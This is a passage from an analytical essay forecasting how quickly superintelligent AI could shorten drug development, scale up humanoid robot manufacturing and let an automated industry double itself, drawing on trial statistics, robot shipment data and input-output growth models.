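His forecast also depends on how quickly a discovery can become a treatment. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, cites an average of 31 months for the work before human trials. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs in the decade to 2020 took about 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval. Phase I, which tests safety and dose on 20 to 100 people, took 2.3 years. Phase II, which tests the drug on up to several hundred patients for signs that it works, took 3.6 years. Phase III, which tests it on 300 to 3,000 patients, took 3.3 years. Regulatory review took the remaining 1.3 years.

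A project that began in January 2030 and kept to these averages would win approval in early 2043. The table shows how much three successive changes would help.

| Years spent on each step | Today's pace | Discovery in six months | Phases II and III also run together | Quick recruitment for a one-year treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
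| Phases II and III | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Review | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 13.1 | 11.0 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Approval | Early 2043 | January 2041 | September 2037 | January 2033 |

Faster discovery alone saves only two years, so the drug would still miss 2040. The trials have to change as well.

The last column assumes that doctors find enough patients within six months, which rarely happens now. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) names slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials as the main causes of delay. For example, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), Generate Biomedicines treated the first patient in its Phase III trials of an AI-optimised asthma antibody in January 2026. The company expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028, and results should follow by early 2029. Recruitment would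 therefore take more than two of the three years. AI systems could shorten it without any advance in biology, by searching medical records for suitable patients and handling the paperwork at hundreds of hospitals.

A drug that works within weeks could be approved even sooner. Amodei suggests that a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. If discovery takes six months and trials and review take a year, a project begun in January 2030 could win approval in mid-2031 at the earliest.

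Most candidates fail, however. Figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, show that about 70% pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25% to 30% pass Phase III. At these rates, about 6% of candidates pass all three phases. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a similar figure, 6.7% in 2023, down from 7.9% three years earlier.

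If better science doubled the success rates in Phases II and III, about 25% of candidates would succeed. (The Phase I rate is too high to double.) A company would then need 8 independent candidates, instead of about 35, to have a 90% chance of at least one approval.

Higher success rates don't by themselves shorten development for a drug that would have succeeded anyway, but they make it cheaper to run Phase II and Phase III trials at the same time. Companies now wait for Phase II results before starting Phase III because two-thirds of drugs fail Phase II. If two-thirds passed, starting Phase III early would waste money only one time in three.

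Trials could still run short of patients. If AI systems proposed 10,000 good drugs and each needed 1,000 volunteers, the trials would have to recruit ten million people. Better predictions of which drugs will work would therefore help more than a longer list of candidates.

### Why the Covid-19 vaccines are a poor guide

The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast medicine can move. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and argues that two months would have been enough. Routine procedure added time even in the emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a key FDA meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, partly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

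But the vaccines had advantages that most drugs lack. Researchers had already spent years studying mRNA vaccines and related coronaviruses. Governments paid for factories and doses before the results were in, so companies could start manufacturing during the trials. The virus was spreading so quickly that large trials soon recorded enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. American regulators also first authorised the vaccines for emergency use, and did not fully approve the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until August 2021. BIO (2021), the biotechnology industry's trade association, said the speed of Covid-19 development was "not the norm".

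A drug meant to prevent dementia might need years of treatment before doctors could see any difference. Money and planning can't remove that wait.

Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. Detecting an effect half as large does take about four times as many patients. But trials also need many patients to check that a drug is safe. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib cleared or almost cleared the skin of about 70% of patients within 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo, according to Takeda (2026). The company's trials included nearly 3,000 patients, although a few dozen would have been enough to show a difference that large.

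Large trials can catch rare side effects. If a drug harms one person in 1,000, researchers have to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If the harm takes five years to appear, the trial also has to last five years. Regulators could approve drugs sooner by accepting more uncertainty, but patients would bear the risk.

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

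Current AI systems have produced encouraging but limited results in drug discovery. By October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had won full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, which Takeda expects the FDA to decide on in the first quarter of 2027. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using both physics-based simulation and machine learning, and the company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. The drug will have taken about seven years to get from identification to an FDA decision.

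Rentosertib has a stronger claim, since AI chose both the protein it blocks and the molecule itself. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, tested it in a trial of 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Estimates from a trial that small can easily be too high. The Phase III trial of about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due in October 2029, though each patient takes the drug for only one year.

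IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, only slightly above the FDA's general figure of 70%. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) warns that the early advantage may not last into later trials, citing a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial.

Phase II matters more because it is where drugs first have to work. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies pass it, compared with 29% across the industry. The data are limited, but if that difference held up, these companies would already be halfway to doubling the success rate.

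None of this has made trials shorter. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Most of the drugs in those figures entered trials long before today's AI systems existed, so the figures are a better guide to how long trials take now than to how much superintelligence could shorten them.

### Can simulation replace the wait?

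The largest savings would come from predicting trial results without running the trials. BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, simulates patients, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that five of the first six were right, including one that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would fail. The incorrect forecast was that another Novartis drug would prevent heart attacks and strokes. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

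Researchers at Stanford used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 past trials in less than a week. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they targeted genes with switch-like activity in particular cell types. That would raise the 6.7% success rate reported by In Vivo to about 10%. The agents also proposed a lung cancer treatment using only information from before January 2025, and a drug company independently pursued the same broad strategy months later. The Stanford team still plans to test the agents' other proposals in laboratories.

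Doctors could also measure something that changes early, such as a protein in the blood, instead of waiting for the disease to progress. Insilico went back to blood samples from just over 40 patients in its rentosertib trial and applied six "ageing clocks", AI models that estimate biological age. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging*, patients on the drug appeared 2.6 to 6.2 years younger, with the strongest effect around the fourth week.

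A reliable ageing clock could shorten a trial from decades to months. But researchers disagree about how well these clocks predict health, and the patients in this trial were already ill. The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted in Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*, calls the drug encouraging but says there is no definitive trial yet. To show that resetting a clock makes people live longer, researchers would have to follow them for years. Records from past trials could help, but a clock might no longer predict health when a drug acts in an entirely new way. In the 2030s, simulations and early markers will therefore probably be more useful for choosing which drugs to test than for replacing the final trials.

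Industrial technology is easier to test than medicine. An engineer can run a new robot joint day and night under extra load and learn within weeks how it wears. If it breaks, no patient is harmed, and the next version can be tested as soon as a workshop has made the parts. Some industrial tests are slow, such as those that measure how batteries or reactor materials age. But a robot design could go through dozens of revisions by 2033, when a drug taken for a year might only just be reaching its first paying patients.

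## The first years: AI-directed workers and the growth of robot production

A good robot design is of little use until factories have made many copies, so for the first few years people would still do most of the world's physical work. AI would raise production fastest by helping them do it better.

In a Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that AI-directed workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to grow that much.

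### How AI could direct workers

The AI could advise each worker through a phone or an earpiece. It could also compare how thousands of workers do a job to find the fastest order for the steps, and time deliveries so that the assembly line never runs out of parts.

Davidson and Hadshar get their estimate by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
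| More productive workers | 2 times | The best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | No study, only the expectation that office workers would change jobs |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

The first factor comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average, and a second study implies 1.9 times. Only about one worker in 700 is that good, and AI would have to bring nearly everyone else to that level. AI can pass on a skilled worker's knowledge through an earpiece, but not her strength or steady hands. In a reply to readers, Forethought's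 researchers admit that instruction alone might not be enough. But they also cite a study that found much wider gaps between workers, so the factor could also be too low.

Three studies of firms support the second factor. They imply that moving from the average to two standard deviations above average would make a firm 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar don't assume a larger move because AI would take longer to improve a firm's equipment than its planning.

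### Why the gains don't simply multiply

The first two factors overlap. A top firm may be productive partly because it employs better workers, in which case the estimate counts those workers twice.

Extra labour also brings diminishing returns while the machines stay the same. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, are equivalent to four times the original workforce. In the standard production formula, with an exponent of 0.35 on capital, this multiplies output by 2.5 instead of 4. Making firms three times as efficient would then raise output to 7.4 times its original level. If the overlap reduces that last gain from 3 to 2, output would rise to 4.9 times its original level.

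The manual workforce might not double either. One reader of Forethought's note pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost office jobs might prefer to live on benefits. Subsistence farmers are a larger pool of potential workers, but someone would first have to build the tractors to replace them. If the manual workforce grew by only 30%, the total would be 3.7.

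The same reader objected, more seriously, that many plants have no idle hours to fill. Metal plants, chemical plants and most mines already run day and night. Factories that make finished goods run for about 100 hours a week, according to an AI model the reader consulted. Running them for all 168 hours would raise their output by 68%, but only if suppliers could deliver 68% more steel and plastic. The reader concluded that AI direction could not produce ten times as much of the same goods, but it might produce goods worth ten times as much if factories switched from cars to products such as robots, which need much less material.

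This objection is convincing for the first few years. AI could reduce waste and speed up repairs, but a doubling of physical output is much easier to defend than a tenfold rise. Even a doubling would take time, because an AI system would have to learn things nobody has written down, such as which machine needs a screw tightened before each shift.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Much larger increases depend on robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

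| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms already do a lot of factory work, especially in the car and electronics industries. North American manufacturers ordered 10,989 industrial robots in the third quarter of 2026, about 25% more than a year earlier, according to American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026).

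Humanoids get the most attention because they could, in principle, use tools and buildings designed for people. Omdia counted 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while the market research firm IDC counted 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). IDC put total revenue at about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 per robot. The parts alone for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. One likely reason for the gap is that many of the robots sold were small. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids from AgiBot, the largest manufacturer by IDC's count, were full-size.

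Sales of humanoid robots grew quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts first-half shipments at over 22,000. More than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the first half and expects about 60,000 for the whole year, GDN Online (2026) reports. Production is therefore still doubling every six or seven months.

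Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That is about 4,000 robots for industry worldwide. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts the share for industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots that perform or greet customers. IT Home reported that theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, and that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

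Sales figures also don't show how well a robot works or how often it breaks down. Denain and Rivière judge that most current humanoids can't do much useful work. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) describes clear progress at Beijing's 2026 half marathon for humanoids, but running tests balance and endurance, not whether a hand can plug in a cable. Robots from the Chinese company Galbot have moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies, which is a better sign that they can do useful work. IT Home notes that this kind of shop work exposes faults that laboratory tests miss, because the stock changes constantly and the shops never close.

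### How fast production has grown in emergencies

If humanoid robots became good enough to do most manual jobs, demand for them would be almost unlimited, and manufacturers would try to expand much faster than usual. Denain and Rivière looked at wars for evidence of how much faster they could expand. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand jumped.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
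|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

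The speed-up range of 1.4 to 2.2 excludes the rubber and drone examples. The rubber industry started from almost nothing, so its growth rate is a poor guide to how fast an established industry can grow. Even with government funding, it took four years to build.

Robot production could grow more slowly or more quickly than these cases suggest. Wartime governments could order car companies to make tanks, and few governments would do the same for robots in peacetime. But a machine that could replace a manual worker would be worth far more to its buyers than anything in the table, so investors would probably spend more to remove each obstacle.

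### Factories and gears

To make more robots, manufacturers first need factory space. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in the West. Western companies could instead convert car plants in six to ten months.

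Tesla removed two car assembly lines in Fremont, California, in 46 days to make room for its Optimus humanoid robot and started production there in October 2026, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. According to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026), the company has not said how many it has made, and managers consider the hand the hardest part to get right. Musk expects production to take at least a year to reach full speed, much longer than it took to clear the floor.

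Factory space and labor shouldn't seriously limit robot production. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build those plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The calculation is based on Agility Robotics' target for a factory that currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year. Denain and Rivière reduce the target by 40%, but it is still at least 12 times the factory's actual output. However, car plants already make about as many vehicles per square foot as the reduced target implies for robots, so it is a reasonable goal for a mature industry.

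Parts, especially reducers, are a tighter limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot needs a set of precise gears, called a reducer, between the motor and the joint. The low- to mid-range humanoid in the Epoch calculation has 6 planetary reducers (in the thighs, for example), 4 cycloidal reducers (in the elbows, for example), and 12 small strain wave reducers (in the wrists, for example). The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids.

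| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These figures assume that humanoids get every part, so the real limits are lower. If Optimus used the same gears, Musk's target for Fremont alone would require twice the world's current output of planetary reducers. Tesla designs its own gearboxes, but it or a supplier still has to manufacture them.

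Giving robots skilful hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière write that Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or motorised joints, in each hand, while McKinsey counts 50 in both hands together. If other manufacturers copied the design, each robot could need three times as many reducers as in the Epoch calculation. But many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs don't require such hands, and better software can partly make up for simple hands. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers.

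McKinsey also expects shortages of gears but disagrees about which type's production is hardest to expand. It considers cycloidal reducers easier to scale up than strain wave reducers, which only a few companies make and which need special tooling. It also lists the magnets in the motors as a risk, because China has about 90% of the world's capacity for processing them. Suppliers also won't invest in large factories until robot makers place large orders, and robot makers can't sell many robots until parts get cheaper. A surge in demand would solve this problem, but suppliers would still need time to build the factories.

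### A surge in demand at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine all this in a scenario where robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that manufacturers are then making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, or growing it 2.5-fold a year. A wartime speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times would raise this growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years, production would be roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

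A company that starts a factory at the end of 2027 gets few robots from it in 2028, and gear makers face similar delays. Existing plans would double the supply of reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surges, a 10-fold to 30-fold increase by 2030 is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Allowing for these delays, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, particularly with reducers, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

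The lower range is cautious. To get from 200,000 to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years, production would have to double every 9 to 12 months, and it was already growing at least that fast before the surge. The plausible range requires doubling every 6 to 8 months.

Other robots could arrive sooner. Denain and Rivière expect 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year by the end of 2030, because they are simpler to make and need fewer small reducers. They also think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable. Ukrainian workshops increased drone production before they had any large factories.

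### The same surge in 2030

If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the surge would come three years later and start from a larger industry. IDC and Smart Analytics Global both forecast production of about half a million humanoids a year by 2030. Suppose that by the end of 2030 production has reached that level, and superintelligence has produced the software and a durable design for a robot that can do most manual work. Suppose also that production grows as much in the next three years as in the Epoch scenario, then doubles in each of the following two years.

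| Humanoids per year | End of 2030 | End of 2033 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearly achievable" growth | 0.5 million | 4 to 8 million | 15 to 30 million |
| "Plausible" growth | 0.5 million | 13 to 25 million | 50 to 100 million |

Manufacturers would have made 20 to 40 million humanoids by the end of 2035 at the slower rate, and 65 to 130 million at the faster rate. Each could work about three times as many hours as a person, so even 130 million would do the work of fewer than 400 million people, while billions of people do physical jobs.

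The assumption about the design is the most doubtful. Superintelligence might write the control software within weeks, but engineers would still have to test whether a robot's fingers last for a year of work. If this testing took until the end of 2032, production at the end of 2035 would be closer to the 2033 figures in the table. The starting point, however, could be too low. If Tesla reached its target for Fremont on time, it alone would be making twice as many humanoids in 2027 as the forecasters expect from the whole world in 2030.

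The top of the faster range, a hundred million humanoids a year, would require 200 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now and about 200 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

### Could production reach a billion a year?

Benjamin Todd gives a much higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He thinks car factories could switch to making robots and produce about a billion a year, perhaps in under five years, though he says it could take much longer.

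His argument is based on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and if each weighs 1,500 kilograms, that is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If the car industry kept half of its capacity, by weight, after switching to humanoids, it could produce about 840 million a year.

Todd expects plenty of buyers for humanoid robots because they should become much cheaper. In other industries, costs often fall by around 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production would reduce the price of a humanoid from about $100,000 to $10,000. If the robot ran day and night for three years, it would cost about 40 cents an hour, or less than $1 with maintenance and electricity. Running the AI might add $10 an hour at first, but he expects better algorithms to make this cost negligible within six years.

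The cost estimate is plausible, but weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. Much of a car is pressed steel and glass, while a robot depends on small, precise parts that car plants produce in far smaller numbers. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, or 2,000 times current output. To reach that output in five years, gear makers would have to double production every five and a half months. Todd acknowledges that a particular part could become the bottleneck.

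He calculates that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of doubling every year. Starting from the roughly 60,000 expected in 2026, it would take 14 years.

One commenter on Todd's post guessed that robot production would reach a billion a year within about one year of superintelligence. They argued that SpaceX already seems to move about five times faster than Blue Origin, even though SpaceX's engineers think at human speed and can't copy themselves. That is a fair reason to expect superintelligence to beat historical rates. But going from half a million robots a year to a billion within a year would require production to double about every five weeks, and the fastest factories take at least six months to build. Such growth would be possible only if companies had already built most of the capacity, or if the AI found a way to make robots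 that hardly resembled current manufacturing.

Others expect a much slower increase. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's opponent estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a first working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. The opponent compares the robots to Waymo's driverless cars, which already work but will need years to replace most taxis. If the prototype came in 2030, there would be 100 million robots in 2040 at the earliest, about five years later than in the faster row of the table. But Waymo has had to win approval from regulators and compete with cheap human drivers, so its expansion may show more about permits and prices than about how fast factories can grow.

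### What superintelligence and robot labour would add

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion. They also mostly leave out how robots could help make more robots. Both choices make their figures too low for a world with superintelligence.

A superintelligent system could redesign a humanoid to use fewer reducers, or plan a factory so that its machines work properly on the first day. Todd guesses that such help could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past, though he gives no calculation. Installing and testing machinery takes time, which would probably keep the gain near the low end of that range at first. If expansion were twice as fast, the 2033 figures in the table would be reached in mid-2032.

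Robot labour would make little difference to assembly, because assembly needs so few people. If robots replaced workers one for one, just over 1% of the ten million robots made in a year could run every plant that made them. Robots would be more useful for building factories around the clock and for staffing the mines and workshops that supply the parts. But a gear-cutting machine works no faster when a robot loads it, so the robots would have to make more of these machines before they could make many more reducers.

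## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

A workshop that cuts gears for robots buys its cutting machines from a machine-tool factory. That factory needs steel and electricity, and the steelworks and power stations need machines too. If robots staffed all these plants, production could grow only as fast as the plants together could build copies of themselves. Data on today's factories give some idea of how long that would take.

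### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought contains two rough estimates. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

One estimate starts from factories. It compares the value of their buildings and equipment with the value they add each year, meaning their sales minus the materials and services they buy:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

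A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. If it added only $0.5 billion, the copy would take two years. American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years. (The note prints the fraction upside down and gives the amounts in billions. They must be trillions, because manufacturing is about a tenth of the American economy, which produced roughly $26 trillion that year.)

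Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and hurrying costs extra, but they consider this a small problem because companies have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. The ratio also leaves out labour, which accounts for roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would probably cost less than human labour, and Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that cost.

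The largest adjustment is for AI management. Davidson and Hadshar first estimate its effect on workers and firms as a factor of six, then lower this to between two and four because it is hard to build new factories quickly. The lower factor cuts the estimated time for an automated industry to copy itself from two years to between six months and a year.

The simple ratio also leaves out two effects that nearly cancel. New machines can start work before the whole copy is finished, which shortens the doubling time to 0.69 × 2.1, or 1.4 years, if growth compounds continuously. But some of the value added must go to replacing worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

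The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI direction, might do twice as much per hour as the average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the $100,000 includes only rent for the factory, and a growing robot population would need new factories. Suppose rent makes up $20,000 of the price and normally pays for the factory over ten years. If the robot population has to double in one year, the factory's cost has to be recovered in one year too, so the $20,000 becomes $200,000. Each robot then costs $280,000, or 14 months of its work. A slightly longer doubling time allows longer to recover the factory's cost, which lowers the cost of each robot. At about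 13 months, the doubling time equals the time a robot takes to earn its cost.

A five-month doubling time would also require companies to build new factories within weeks, when they usually take one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar think these two corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then reduce it to about a year or less, because half the cost of making a robot might be human office and design work that AI could do almost for free.

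Both estimates therefore come to about a year, but they depend heavily on the adjustments. If AI management added nothing, the factory estimate would stay near two years. The robot estimate values work at today's wages, which would probably fall as robots multiplied, and it counts the $240,000 a robot could earn from work that doesn't produce robots, such as waiting on tables. Davidson and Hadshar give the robot estimate less weight. They describe the likely doubling time as "on the order of a year" in one place and a few years in another. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

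The factory estimate also leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that manufacturers would need to copy themselves. These may need much more capital for each dollar of output than factories do. Much of what factories make, such as food and clothing, can't be used to build another factory.

### What each industry uses and owns

Input-output tables help to fill these gaps. These official statistics show what each industry buys from every other industry. The aluminium column, for example, records how much smelters spend on electricity, ore and machining, and the aircraft column records how much aluminium goes into planes. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

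The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder writes that the projection was within a couple of percentage points. American military planners later used the tables to study how quickly industry could prepare for another war.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate an economy's maximum growth rate from this kind of information. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it does not use up in production. Such an economy makes nothing for people to consume, so the rate is a ceiling for a given set of production methods.

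### An economy with two products

A hypothetical economy that produces only machines and electricity shows how the calculation works. Making one machine a year takes 0.5 machines of capital and 0.25 units of electricity. Generating one unit of electricity a year takes 2 machines and no fuel.

Suppose the economy has 100 machines. Fifty of them work in a machine factory and make 100 new machines a year. The factory uses 25 units of electricity, which the other fifty machines generate. The economy therefore makes as many machines in a year as it already has:

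g = 1 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 2) = 1

Each new machine goes to work as soon as it is finished, so the stock doubles in 0.69 years, or a little over eight months.

The same answer comes from two equations. If the economy makes m machines and e units of electricity a year, then

m = g × (0.5m + 2e)

e = 0.25m

The expression in brackets is the total stock of machines, and all new machines add to it. The second equation sets electricity output equal to what the machine factory uses. Substituting 0.25m for e gives g = 1 again. An economy with more products needs one equation for each.

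Now suppose 10% of the machines wear out each year. Ten of the 100 new machines replace old ones, so g falls to 0.9 and the doubling time rises to just over nine months.

Suppose also that power stations need twice as much capital, or 4 machines for each unit of electricity. The growth rate becomes

g = 1 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 4) − 0.1 = 0.57

The economy now takes 1.2 years to double, and two-thirds of its machines are in power stations. Growth has fallen by more than a third, even though the factory uses no more electricity per machine than before, because an industry that needs a lot of capital can slow down everything that depends on it.

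The economy also has to keep the right proportion of its machines in each industry. If 90 of the 100 machines were in power stations, most of their electricity would be wasted until the factory grew enough to use it. Today's economy has the wrong proportions for maximum growth, as the second part of Binder's work discusses, and correcting them would take years.

### American industry without human workers

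Binder does this calculation for 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts whose first part he revised in May. He calculates the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together. The data include $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings, and Binder adds $7 trillion of roads, waterworks and public power utilities that private industry depends on.

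If human labour cost nothing and equipment worked as many hours as it does now, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Binder then adds the cost of replacing the workers. He assumes a $30,000 robot body, working nearly all the time, can replace about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year.

Every replaced worker also needs computing. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's computation as Erdil and Besiroglu. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre's building, cooling and power equipment. Such a server could replace about 130 people, partly because people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. That is roughly $3,300 of data centre per worker. (Binder says a server would pay for itself in about a week, but these figures imply two and a half weeks, which is still very fast.)

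The table shows the results, along with a case in which each robot body costs ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate g | Doubling time | g at tenfold costs | Doubling time at tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 years | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
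| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 | 1.0 years |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than human crews, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The calculation assumes that working more hours doesn't shorten a machine's life. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower with round-the-clock use and 0.09 lower with no stops.

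In his August article, Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his own table doesn't support this. With round-the-clock use, the higher costs reduce the growth rate g from 0.79 to 0.46. Growth would be explosive at either rate, but after ten years output would have grown about 2,700-fold with the lower costs and about 100-fold with the higher ones.

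At the lower costs, robots hardly limit growth. A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock earns back its $30,000 cost in about six weeks. The economy still takes around a year to double, because it also has to copy all its other machines and buildings. If equipment were used as much as it is today, making labour free would shorten the doubling time only from 1.2 years to 1.1.

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. These shares are only a rough guide because they use current prices, which would change a great deal.

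### Why the result is so much faster than 3%

With Jones and Tonetti's starting values, the simple growth formula gave an automated economy growth of only 3% a year.

Most of the gap comes from investment. In that economy, a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year and loses 5 cents to depreciation. If the economy invested all its output instead of a fifth, it would grow at 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 a year and double every two years. To double every year, it would need 74 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital.

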